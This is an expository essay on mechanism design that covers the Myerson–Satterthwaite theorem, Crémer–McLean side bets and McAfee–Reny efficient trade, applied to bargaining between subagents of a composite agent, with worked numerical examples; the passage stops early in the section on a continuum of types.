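# Correlated private information and efficient bargaining between subagents

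## Why two privately informed subagents may fail to make an efficient trade

A trade is efficient when the good ends up with whichever party values it more. If each party alone knows what the good is worth to it, the seller has a reason to overstate its cost and the buyer has a reason to understate its value, so some trades that would have benefited both do not happen. This is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for parties who know things the rule-writer does not. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no set of rules that is voluntary for both parties and needs no outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile trade.

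Their theorem assumes that one party's private information reveals nothing about the other's. When the two are correlated, the result can fail, because each party's report is then evidence about the other's. Some researchers model a single mind, human or artificial, as a group of parts that bargain with one another. These parts tend to see many of the same inputs, so their private information may be correlated. Whether the exception applies to them depends on several conditions, most of which economists worked out while studying auctions and markets.

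### Agents made of agents

A *subagent* is a part of a composite agent that has its own preferences and its own information. For example, a software assistant might have a planning part that wants a slot of processor time reserved for its checking part. The slot's value to each part depends on how hard that part's current task is, which only that part can tell. The assistant as a whole does better if the slot moves whenever the planner's value exceeds the checker's cost of giving it up. But no part of the system can observe both amounts, so the decision has to rely on what the parts report, and the checker has a motive to overstate its cost.

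*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models an agent as a committee of subagents to explain preferences that no utility function (a single numerical ranking of outcomes) can describe. For example, an agent might refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, and also refuse the reverse swap. Nobody can exploit this agent, and it behaves like a committee in which one member prefers pepperoni, the other prefers mushroom, and both must approve any change. Wentworth argued that committees of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over finitely many options. His main example was a financial market, whose behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. He left out uncertainty and called extending the argument to it a wide-open problem.

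Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind, persuaded by Nate Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell (2023) argue that the committee members would do better to sign a contract first. Suppose John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. Both would like to switch from mushroom to pepperoni, but they can't get there by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the move from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, each gives up his veto with some probability, and the probabilities are set so that anchovy comes up exactly as often as before. Pepperoni then comes up more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. If the members keep signing such contracts, the committee ends up behaving like one agent with one utility function, unless there is what Wentworth and Lorell call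 a bargaining breakdown.

The argument assumes that John and David hold the same beliefs about which offers will come, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. It also assumes that everyone can see both rankings. If David could profit by misdescribing his taste for anchovy, the two might never reach the contract, and private information is the standard reason bargaining breaks down.

Richard Ngo's idea of *coalitional agency* treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate. He objects to the standard method of merging them, averaging their utility functions, because a member can misreport its utilities to tilt the average. He thinks a coalition should instead adopt a decision procedure that every member does best by following honestly. The formal work so far addresses a different question, whether subagents benefit from joining a coalition. In *Probabilistic Modeling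 of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, define its utility as the logarithm of that probability, and pool the subagents by a weighted geometric average. A member benefits if its expected utility under the pooled distribution is at least as high as under its own. They prove that all members can strictly benefit when there are three or more outcomes, that two differing members cannot both benefit when there are only two, and that an ordinary weighted average never makes all members strictly benefit. These results do not address misreporting, because the pool uses each member's true distribution.

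Economists who model the brain have assumed private information from the start. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) treats the brain as two systems with asymmetric information between them. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) gives a case close to the processor slot. A person does three tasks at once, each handled by a different brain system, and a coordinator divides a fixed supply of processing resources among the systems. The coordinator knows what the first task, a routine motor one, requires, but for the other two it has to rely on the systems' requests, and each system cares only about its own task. The paper bases the private information on anatomy: neurons in one system pick up a stimulus before the others do, and connections between systems are sparse.

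The best the coordinator can do is set caps. Each of the two systems has a guaranteed minimum and gets more only if the other leaves part of its share unused. Easy tasks then go flawlessly and hard ones suffer badly, whereas a coordinator who knew every need would have spread the shortage over all three. If the model is right, private information reduces efficiency even within a single brain. However, Alonso and colleagues assume that the two systems' needs are statistically independent.

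### The terms of the problem

A party's *type* is everything it knows privately: its value or cost, and its beliefs about the other party. Including beliefs matters a great deal when types are correlated, but adds nothing when they are independent, because all of a party's types then hold the same beliefs. The two parties have a *common prior* if, before either learns its own type, they agree on how likely each pair of types is. Each party then updates on its own type. Mechanism design normally assumes that the rule-writer shares the common prior.

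In a mechanism, both parties report their types, and the rules use the two reports to determine whether the good changes hands and who pays what. The mechanism is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is each party's best reply to truthful reporting by the other. We can consider only such mechanisms without losing generality, because the designer can build into the rules any exaggeration a party would practise in another bargaining game, so the party gains nothing by lying. Economists call this the revelation principle. It lets an impossibility result for incentive compatible mechanisms extend to haggling, sealed bids and every other procedure.

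*Voluntary participation* means that each subagent, once it knows its type, expects at least as much from the mechanism as from staying out, whatever that type is. The timing matters because a seller that knows its cost is high expects to gain less than one that doesn't yet know its cost, and may therefore stay out.

There are two kinds of budget balance. Under *budget balance on average*, the payments sum to zero in expectation but may not sum to zero in a given trade, so a *broker* (a third party with no private information) covers the deficits and keeps the surpluses. Under *budget balance in every outcome*, the payments sum to zero whatever the parties report, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays and no broker is needed.

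An *information rent* is the expected gain that a mechanism must leave a party to keep it from misreporting its type. A seller with a low cost can always claim a high one, so it will report honestly only if it expects to gain at least as much as it would by lying.

### The theorem and its proof

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each has a continuous distribution with positive density over some interval. The two intervals overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both parties are risk neutral, with payoffs linear in money, so an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has. No outsider subsidizes the trade. Under these assumptions, no mechanism is incentive compatible, voluntary and efficient.

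The proof works by adding up rents. Take a seller of some cost and compare it with a seller whose cost is slightly higher. The first can pose as the second, sell with the second's probability, and pocket the difference in cost each time it sells. So as cost falls, the seller's expected gain has to rise at a rate equal to its probability of selling. Starting from the highest-cost seller and working down gives the rent of every type, and the same reasoning run upward from the lowest-value buyer gives the buyer's rents. Efficiency leaves no freedom in the probabilities, because a seller of cost $t$ must sell exactly when the buyer's value is above $t$. All that remains open is what the two worst-placed types receive. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that the seller's cost is at most $t$, and $G(t)$ for the probability that the buyer's value is at most $t$. Setting the total of the rents equal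 to the total gains from trade yields

$$U_{\text{seller}}(\bar c) + U_{\text{buyer}}(\underline v) = -\int_{\underline v}^{\bar c} \bigl(1-G(t)\bigr)\,F(t)\,dt,$$

where $\bar c$ is the highest possible cost and $\underline v$ the lowest possible value. If the intervals overlap, the right-hand side is negative. At least one of the two worst-placed types then expects a loss and stays out. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, puts the idea in a sentence: under efficiency the rents of the two parties together exceed the gains from trade.

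The same integral gives the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. When cost and value are both uniform between 0 and 1, this subsidy is 1/6. The expected gains from efficient trade are also 1/6, as is each party's rent, so the two rents add up to twice the gains.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's set-up, the buyer's payment goes straight to the seller, so the budget balances in every outcome. The proof requires the budget to balance only on average, because it compares expected totals. A broker who only needs to break even on average therefore cannot make the trade efficient either. The derivation in McAfee's appendix imposes only this weaker condition.

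Several of the theorem's assumptions may not hold for the parts of a mind, and the most important of these is voluntary participation. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that are efficient and need no subsidy, but under which some types expect to lose by taking part. Wentworth's committee members have a veto, so they can stay out. A software module that its designer can overrule has no such right, and the theorem does not limit how well a designer can do with such modules. It applies to subagents that can refuse a deal, or at least stop cooperating when the deal is bad for them.

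The impossibility result also assumes that utility is linear in money. Garratt and Pycia drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) and find that efficient trade is possible when the parties' utilities do not respond too strongly to their private information. In a later version of the paper, they add that enough risk aversion or large enough wealth effects can also make it possible. The result further assumes that the object is indivisible. McAfee notes that efficient exchange is sometimes possible when a good comes in continuous quantities, and processor time is closer to such a good than a house is. He also notes that the loss per trader shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, which helps a composite agent with many interchangeable subagents but not one with only two.

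Substantial trade is still possible under the theorem. For the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism moves the object whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64 of a unit, about 84 percent of the 1/6 that fully efficient trade would produce. A game in which both sides name a price and split the difference achieves the same gain. McAfee proves that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, even a single posted price secures at least half of the possible gains, provided it lies between the two medians.

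### A numerical example

Suppose the assistant's checking part has a processor slot that its planning part could buy. The seller's cost is 0 or 4 and the buyer's value is 1 or 5, each with probability one half. The levels 0 and 1 are low, and 4 and 5 are high. The *match probability* $q$ is the chance that both parties have the same level, low or high. Both levels are low with probability $q/2$ and both are high with probability $q/2$, while each of the two mixed cases has probability $(1-q)/2$. At $q = 0.5$ the levels are independent, so a party learns nothing about the other's level from its own.

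Trade is worthwhile in three of the four cases. It gains 1 when both levels are low (5 − 4 gives the same when both are high) and 5 when a cost of 0 meets a value of 5. When a cost of 4 meets a value of 1, trade would destroy 3, so the slot should stay where it is. The expected gains from efficient trade are

$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{q}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1-q}{2}\cdot 5 = 2.5 - 1.5q,$$

which is 1.75 at $q = 0.5$.

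The theorem does not settle this case by itself, because the types are isolated points, and Myerson and Satterthwaite warn that the result can fail for such types. In their counterexample, the cost is 1 or 4, the value is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every efficient trade. It works because a seller who pretends to have a cost of 4 never sells, so the seller gains nothing by pretending and the rents are zero. But with costs of 0 and 4 and values of 1 and 5, a seller who pretends to have the high cost still sells to every high-value buyer. No fixed price works either, since the low-cost, low-value pair needs a price of at most 1 and the high-cost, high-value pair needs a price of at least 4.

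When $q = 0.5$, a seller with cost 4 sells half the time, so its average cost is 2, and it will take part only if its expected payment is at least 2. A seller with cost 0 could claim a cost of 4 and keep that whole payment as rent, so truthful reporting must give it a rent of at least 2. Half of all sellers have cost 0, so the seller's rent averages at least 1.

A buyer with value 1 gets the slot half the time and will pay at most 0.5 on average. A buyer with value 5 can claim a value of 1, get the slot half the time (worth 2.5 to it) and pay at most 0.5, which leaves it at least 2. Half of all buyers have value 5, so the buyer's rent also averages 1. The two rents total 2, but the gains are only 1.75, so the shortfall is 0.25.

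A broker can eliminate the inefficiency entirely if it is willing to lose an average of 0.25 per meeting between the two parties, counting meetings that end without a trade. When they do trade, the broker charges the buyer the lowest value level at which the trade would still have happened and pays the seller the highest cost level at which it would still have happened.

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Gain from trade | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Broker's balance |
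|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | no trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two parties' types are independent, each row has probability one quarter, so the broker's average balance is (1 − 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25. The broker loses money only in the second row, where the gain from trade is largest and both parties have a reason to hide their types.

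Without a subsidy, the two must give up some trades. Let $a$ be the probability that they trade when both levels are low and $b$ the probability when both are high. By the calculation above, the seller's rent averages $b$ and the buyer's $a$, while the gains average $(5 + a + b)/4$. The gains cover the rents only if $a + b$ is at most 5/3, which limits the gains to 5/3 as well, or about 1.67. The following rule achieves that maximum. When the cost is 0 and the value is 5, they trade at a price of 2.5. When both levels are low, they trade at a price of 1 with probability 5/6, and when both are high, they trade at a price of 4 with the same probability. Every payment goes from buyer to seller, neither party gains by lying, and neither ever trades at a loss. However, when both levels are low or both are high, they miss a gain of 1 one time in six. The average loss is 1/12, just under 5 percent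 of the available gains.

That is a small loss, and a composite agent might well live with it. The uniform case loses about 16 percent.

### What subagents pay with

All of these calculations require a form of money that either party can transfer to the other and that each values at a constant rate. Inside a composite agent, this could be a budget of internal credits that a designer issues and subagents spend on processor time or tool calls. It could also be compute, which subagents transfer directly, or future influence, where a subagent that gives way today receives more weight in later decisions. Wentworth's market already has something like this in the wealth that passes between traders.

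None of these is as good as cash. The tenth hour of compute is usually worth less to a subagent than the first, so utility is not linear in compute, and if compute is also the good for sale, the payment and the purchase partly cancel. Influence over later decisions is worth nothing to a subagent that cares only about the present task, and someone has to record how much influence each subagent is owed and honour it. Some systems may have no currency at all. Alonso and colleagues interpret the neurobiology this way. Their coordinator can compensate a system only through the allocation itself, so it can do no better than caps. The impossibility theorem for trade and the theorems that escape it all assume that money exists.

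The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that the parties' private information is independent, which looks least plausible for two parts of one system. If the assistant's input is a difficult problem, the planner and the checker are probably both hard pressed, and $q$ is above one half. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean in 1988, and McAfee and Philip Reny in 1992, showed that a mechanism can use such correlation to recover most or all of the rents, by making what one party pays depend on what the other knows. McAfee writes that this "disables" the theorem. Could two subagents do the same, and reduce their rents from 2 to no more than their gains from trade?

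Correlated private information would let two subagents trade efficiently only under several conditions. The correlation must take a particular form, and the mechanism must turn it into side bets, which are payments that depend on both reports and average zero for a subagent that reports truthfully. The budget must balance, with or without a broker, and no payment can exceed what a subagent is able to lose. A subagent's beliefs must reveal its interests, and whoever sets the bets must know the joint distribution of types, which the subagents may be able to distort. Efficient trade also depends on how much usable correlation from shared inputs and shared training remains once each subagent has seen what the other has seen.

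## The Crémer–McLean theorem and how its side bets are built

Two years before his theorem with Satterthwaite, Myerson found a way to exploit correlation. Most of *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) concerns a seller who has to leave information rents to bidders with independent values. Near the end, he drops the independence assumption and works through a case in which the rents disappear.

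Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100, and each believes with probability 2/3 that the other's value equals its own. The seller, who has no use for the object, sells it to the bidder who reports the higher value, at that value, and picks a winner at random if they tie. Without side bets, a bidder with value 100 expects to gain 15 by claiming 10, because the other bidder's value is 10 with probability 1/3, and in that case the bidder who lies wins half the time and pays 90 less than its true value.

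Myerson's seller therefore attaches a bet to every report of 10. The bidder owes 30 if the other reports 100 and collects 15 if the other reports 10. For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet costs 30 × 1/3 − 15 × 2/3 = 0 on average. A bidder whose value is 100 faces the opposite odds, so the bet would cost it 30 × 2/3 − 15 × 1/3 = 15 on average, exactly what it would otherwise gain by lying. Neither bidder can profit from lying, the object always goes to whoever values it most, and the seller collects 70 on average, which is the object's full expected value to the winner. The seller must be able to pay bidders as well as charge them. Myerson shows that without such payments the best auction raises only 66⅔.

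Crémer and McLean generalized the example. In *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985), they gave sufficient conditions for a seller to capture the whole surplus, even when a buyer's value depends on what other buyers know. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they characterized exactly when this is possible in auctions of a single object. Under *full extraction*, the outcome is efficient and no type keeps any information rent.

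Rents are the obstacle both for Crémer and McLean's seller, who wants revenue, and for two subagents who want to trade. The method can also be used for goals other than raising revenue. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) summarizes the literature as showing that rich enough correlation makes almost any allocation rule implementable.

### The condition on beliefs

A party's belief matrix has one row for each of its types. Each row lists the probabilities that a party of that type assigns to the other party's types. If there are more than two parties, each column stands for one combination of the other parties' types.

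The *Crémer–McLean condition* is that no row is a weighted average of the other rows, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Geometrically, every row has to be a corner of the convex hull of the rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

In the running example, the columns are the seller's costs of 0 and 4, and the buyer's rows are $(q, 1-q)$ for a value of 1 and $(1-q, q)$ for a value of 5. A party with two types fails the theorem's condition only if its two rows are identical, which here means $q = 0.5$.

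With three types, correlation alone is not enough. Suppose each subagent's current task can be light, medium or heavy. Here are two possible belief matrices for the planner, with the planner's own level down the side and the checker's level across the top, each in that order:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0.35 & 0.3 & 0.35\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

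In both matrices, a planner with a heavy task thinks it more likely that the checker's task is heavy too. Matrix $A$ passes because its determinant is 0.15, which is nonzero, so no row is a linear combination of the others and therefore none is a weighted average of them. Matrix $B$ fails because its middle row is the average of the first and third. A planner with a medium task has the same beliefs about the checker's task as someone who knows only that the planner's task is light or heavy with equal probability.

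Under $A$, each type has a bet that breaks even on average for that type but loses money on average for either of the other two. In the table below, negative amounts are payments to the planner.

| Bet meant for | Checker light | Checker medium | Checker heavy | Average cost to a light planner | To a medium planner | To a heavy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light planner | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
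| Medium planner | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Heavy planner | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under $B$, the medium planner has no such bet. If a bet's expected payoff is zero for the medium planner, its expected payoffs for the light and heavy planners must average to zero, so whenever one of them expects to lose by taking the bet, the other expects to gain.

### The stricter condition for dominant strategies

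The Crémer–McLean condition applies to mechanisms that only have to be incentive compatible. Crémer and McLean also considered *dominant strategies*, where a party does best to report truthfully whatever the others report. If a party's report selects its bet, the party may prefer a bet meant for another type when it expects the others to lie. A safer design uses the same schedule of fees for all of the party's types and bases the fee only on the others' reports. Each type's expected fee must equal its rent, which gives one linear equation per type. These equations have a solution for every list of rents only if the rows of the matrix are linearly independent, meaning that its rank equals the number of types.

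With three types, the two conditions are equivalent. Every row sums to one, so three linearly dependent rows lie on a line, and one of them is a weighted average of the others. With four types, the conditions can differ. For example, the rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) are the corners of a parallelogram. None is a weighted average of the others, so each type can have its own bet. But the first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two. Under a single schedule, the expected payments of the first and last types therefore add up to the same total as those of the other two. That schedule can extract all the rents only if the rents of the two pairs also have equal totals.

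Insisting on dominant strategies can reduce revenue considerably. In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2016) studied a single bidder whose value is correlated with an outside signal. They constructed examples with $k$ types in which the best Bayesian mechanism, which requires only truthful equilibrium, earns at least $(k+1)/4$ times as much as the best dominant-strategy mechanism. Albert and colleagues think the usual argument for dominant strategies, that they depend less on getting the beliefs right, matters little here because voluntary participation already depends on those beliefs.

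### How the construction works

*Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) describes Crémer and McLean's mechanism as an auction with a menu of entry fees. The seller starts with an efficient auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy. The standard choice is Vickrey's second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The profit $r_t$ that a bidder of type $t$ expects from this auction is called its rent.

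Before the auction, each bidder learns its own value and then has to choose a fee schedule from the menu, which contains one schedule per type. The fee depends on what the other bidder later reports. Since the choice of schedule doesn't affect the auction, a risk-neutral bidder picks the schedule with the lowest expected fee. The seller must design the menu so that the lowest expected fee for type $t$ is exactly $r_t$.

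Write $p_t$ for the row of beliefs of type $t$, and $p_t \cdot z$ for the average cost to that type of a bet $z$. Suppose $p_t$ lies outside the convex hull of the other rows. Then a hyperplane (a line when there are three columns) separates it from them, and the hyperplane can be turned into a bet as follows:

1. Find the point $h$ in the hull of the other rows that is nearest to $p_t$, and let $d$ be the distance between them.
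2. Take the vector $h - p_t$ as a first draft of the bet. It costs every other type more than it costs type $t$. Because $h$ is the nearest point, the gap is at least $d^2$.
3. Subtract from every entry the draft's average cost to type $t$. Every row sums to one, so this lowers the average cost by the same amount for all types. The resulting bet $z_t$ costs type $t$ nothing and every other type at least $d^2$.
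4. Multiply the bet by a large enough number $\alpha_t$ and add the rent as a flat fee.

The fee schedule for type $t$ is then

$$c_t = r_t + \alpha_t z_t, \qquad \text{where} \quad \alpha_t > \max_{s \neq t} \frac{r_s - r_t}{p_s \cdot z_t} \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_t \geq 0.$$

Type $t$ expects to pay $r_t$ for this schedule, since the bet averages zero for it. Because $r_t$ is its whole profit from the auction, it expects to break even and is just willing to take part. Any other type $s$ expects to pay $r_t + \alpha_t (p_s \cdot z_t)$, which is more than $r_s$, so it would lose by choosing this schedule. The seller builds such a schedule for every type of every bidder and so extracts the full surplus.

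The proof requires finitely many types, because otherwise the maximum in the formula might be infinite. It also assumes that the other bidder reports truthfully. If the other bidder lies, a bet that should average zero may no longer do so, so this version gives only a Bayesian equilibrium.

### Why the condition is necessary

Suppose the condition fails, so that $p_t$ is a weighted average of other rows, $p_t = \sum_{s \neq t} \mu_s p_s$. Let type $t$ have a rent of 0 and every other type a rent of 1. A schedule $c$ that costs type $t$ nothing satisfies

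$$\sum_{s \neq t} \mu_s \,(p_s \cdot c) = p_t \cdot c = 0.$$

The other types' expected fees therefore average zero under the weights $\mu_s$, so at least one of these types expects to pay zero or less if it chooses this schedule. That type keeps its whole rent. No menu can prevent this, so full extraction fails.

This argument uses rents chosen so that extraction fails. With other rents, extraction can succeed even though the condition fails. Albert and colleagues prove that full extraction is possible in their single-bidder model exactly when some convex function of beliefs, evaluated at each type's row, equals minus that type's value. So if one type's beliefs are a mixture of other types' beliefs, its value must be at least the same mixture of their values.

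A similar test applies to the planner under matrix $B$. Suppose the slot is worth 1 to the planner if its task is light, 2 if medium and 5 if heavy, and the checker's cost is 0, 1.5 or 4. An efficient rule gives a medium planner the slot when the cost is 0 or 1.5. The planner believes this has probability 0.65, so the slot is worth 1.3 to it on average, and it will agree to pay at most that.

If light and heavy planners claim to be medium, their expected payments average at most 1.3, whatever bets the payment includes. The light planner gets the slot with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.9 to it, and the heavy planner gets it with probability 0.4, which is worth 2. These values average 1.45, so the planners gain at least 0.15 on average by lying, or 0.3 in total. Any efficient, voluntary mechanism therefore has to leave the light and heavy types rents that add up to at least 0.3.

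If the slot is worth 3 to a medium planner instead of 2, the planner can pay up to 1.95, which is more than 1.45. Suitable bets then extract the full surplus, even though $B$ still fails the Crémer–McLean condition. The condition guarantees full extraction for every possible set of values. A composite agent needs a weaker condition, because it only has to handle the values its subagents actually have.

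### The side bet at q = 0.75

In the running example, costs are 0 or 4, values are 1 or 5, and the match probability is 0.75. The construction starts from the broker's prices in the earlier table, which make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. A buyer with value 1 earns no rent. A buyer with value 5 faces a cost of 0 with probability 0.25, in which case it pays 1 for the slot and gains 4. When the cost is 4, it pays 5 and gains nothing. Its expected rent is therefore 1.

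The buyer's rows are (0.75, 0.25) for a value of 1 and (0.25, 0.75) for a value of 5. The bet for the low-value buyer starts as the second row minus the first, (−0.5, 0.5). This costs the low-value buyer −0.25 on average, and subtracting that from both entries gives (−0.25, 0.75). The high-value buyer would lose 0.5 on this bet but has a rent of 1 at stake, so the bet must double to (−0.5, 1.5).

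If the seller's cost is low, a buyer who reports 1 therefore pays 1 for the slot and gets 0.5 back. If the cost is high, there is no trade, but the buyer still pays 1.5. A buyer who reports 5 pays 5 for the slot, whatever the cost.

| Buyer's true value | Reported value | Gain if cost is 0 | Gain if cost is 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0 |
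| 1 | 5 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | +4.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 × 4.5 − 0.75 × 1.5 = 0 |

On average, the bet costs a low-value buyer 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0. It costs a high-value buyer 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1, which cancels the gain from lying. The high-value buyer is then indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and a slightly larger bet would make lying worse.

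With only two types, the same bet can also be used in a dominant-strategy mechanism. The broker keeps the prices in the earlier table and makes every buyer take the bet, whatever it reports. A buyer with value 5 then pays 0.5 when the seller's cost is low and 6.5 when it is high, which still averages 5. The buyer's best report no longer depends on what it expects the seller to report, but it now loses money whenever the seller's cost is high.

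The seller's bet mirrors the buyer's. A seller who reports a cost of 4 receives 4 if it sells. It also receives 0.5 if the buyer's value is high and pays 1.5 if the value is low. A seller who reports a cost of 0 gives up the slot without payment. All four types expect to break even, and the broker collects all the expected gains from trade, 1.375.

Part of the improvement comes from the correlation itself, without the bets. The rents arise when a cost of 0 meets a value of 5, which happens less often as $q$ rises. At $q = 0.75$, the two parties' rents average 0.5 each. Their total of 1 is less than the 1.375 of gains, so the broker could finance efficient trade from the table's prices alone. In this example, that holds whenever $q$ is at least 0.6. The bets are needed to remove the remaining rents, or to reach efficiency with these prices when the correlation is weaker.

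Truthful reporting may not be the only equilibrium. Myerson pointed out that his auction has another, in which both bidders always report 10. Each then collects 15 every time and often gets the object cheaply as well. In the trade example, the buyer is tempted to report a low value and the seller a high cost. If both did so, no trade would take place and each would pay 1.5, so this pair of lies is not an equilibrium.

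### Why almost every distribution passes

Suppose a party has $m$ types and the other parties have at least $m$ possible type profiles between them. The rows of its belief matrix are then linearly dependent only if certain determinants are exactly zero, which happens with probability zero when the probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Matrix $B$ fails, but it would pass if its middle row changed slightly, from (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) to (0.34, 0.32, 0.34).

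The argument breaks down if a party has more types than the others have profiles. Suppose the planner has three levels but the checker only two. The planner's three rows are then points on a line segment, which has only two ends, so at least one row always fails the condition. With two subagents, the guarantee therefore covers both only if they have the same number of types. If there were three subagents with $m$ types each, the limit would be much looser, since each would face $m^2$ profiles.

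The guarantee also requires the number of types to be fixed in advance. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that the guarantee depends on which family of priors one considers, and economists still disagree about what counts as a typical case.

The proof works even when the correlation is weak. A row only has to lie outside the convex hull of the others, and if it lies very close, a larger multiplier compensates. In the running example, a broker can use the bets to remove all the rents at $q = 0.501$ but none at $q = 0.5$, and the bets grow without limit as $q$ approaches 0.5. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, found that full extraction in a market for data can also require unboundedly large payments in both directions.

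In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon call these results a puzzle for mechanism design. If the theorem described the world, private information would often be worthless to whoever held it, and sellers would routinely use complicated random contracts. Neither seems realistic. The proof is sound, so these implications must come from its assumptions, several of which are demanding. For instance, the low-value buyer accepts its bet before it knows the seller's cost, and then sometimes pays 1.5 and receives nothing. If parties could withdraw after learning the bet's outcome, full extraction would be impossible in general, as *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes.

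### Detectability and duality

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, restate the condition in terms of bets. They call a type *detectable* if some bet costs it nothing on average and costs every other type a positive amount. When the bets can depend on only finitely many outcomes, full extraction for arbitrary rents requires every type to be detectable. With finitely many types, this is equivalent to the Crémer–McLean condition. With infinitely many types, the two conditions can differ, and then a mechanism may have to leave some types a small rent.

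Their other contribution is a proof by duality. They treat the search for fee schedules as an optimization problem in which the designer minimizes the largest remaining rent or gain from lying. The variables of the dual problem are weights on pairs of types, one of which imitates the other. If the designer could not get this maximum arbitrarily close to zero, the weights would describe groups of imitators whose beliefs average exactly to those of the type they imitate. The Crémer–McLean condition rules out every such group except a type that "imitates" itself, which gains nothing by doing so. The designer can therefore bring the maximum as close to zero as desired.

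With finitely many types and given rents, the same reasoning leaves exactly two possibilities for each type $t$. Either there is a fee schedule that costs type $t$ its rent $r_t$ and costs every other type $s$ at least $r_s$, or there are nonnegative weights $\mu_s$, summing to one, with

$$\sum_{s \neq t} \mu_s\, p_s = p_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s \neq t} \mu_s\, r_s > r_t.$$

In the second case, every bet has the same expected payoff for type $t$ as for the weighted mixture of imitators, and the imitators' average rent is more than type $t$ can be charged. Both halves of the theorem follow, because the weights cannot exist if the condition holds, and some list of rents satisfies the inequality if it fails.

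### What to compute

To test whether two subagents pass, one derives each party's belief matrix from the joint distribution of their types. Both parties have to pass, and if they have different numbers of types, one can pass while the other fails. For each row of a matrix, a linear program can search for nonnegative weights on the other rows that sum to one and reproduce that row. If no such weights exist, the row passes, and the dual of the program supplies a bet. If they do exist, the next step is to compare rents, as in the planner example with values of 1, 2 and 5. Extraction fails only if some such mixture of imitators has a higher average rent than the type they imitate.

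Reporting the distance $d$ from each row to the hull of the others is better than reporting only pass or fail. Almost every matrix passes. Even when types are independent, a matrix estimated from a finite sample will usually pass because sampling error makes its rows differ. The smallest distance is 0.37 in matrix $A$ and 0 in matrix $B$. For the buyer in the running example, it is $\sqrt{2}\,|2q-1|$, which is 0.71 at $q = 0.75$ and falls to 0 at $q = 0.5$.

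Exact failures are usually visible in the matrix. Two rows may be identical, in which case no bet can separate the two types. If their rents differ, the type with the larger rent keeps at least the difference. A row may also lie between others, as in $B$. In a near failure, the program still finds a bet for every type, but the multipliers $\alpha_t$ become very large wherever another type has a larger rent.

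## The McAfee–Reny theorem and efficient trade through a broker

Crémer and McLean's construction needs a finite number of types. If the processor slot can be worth any amount between 0 and 1, each bet is meant for one type, but other types are arbitrarily close to it, and there may be no multiplier large enough to deter them all. McAfee and Reny's 1992 paper solves this by leaving each type a rent, which the designer can make as small as they like. It also applies the method to a single buyer and a single seller, the case that matters for two subagents.

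### The theorem for a continuum of types

Let a party's type $t$ be any number from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be what the other party reports. A party of type $t$ believes that $s$ has density $f(s \mid t)$. As in the finite case, it picks the schedule with the lowest expected fee from a finite menu $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and later pays $z_n(s)$. Type $t$ therefore pays on average

$$y(t) = \min_{n} \int_0^1 z_n(s)\, f(s \mid t)\, ds.$$

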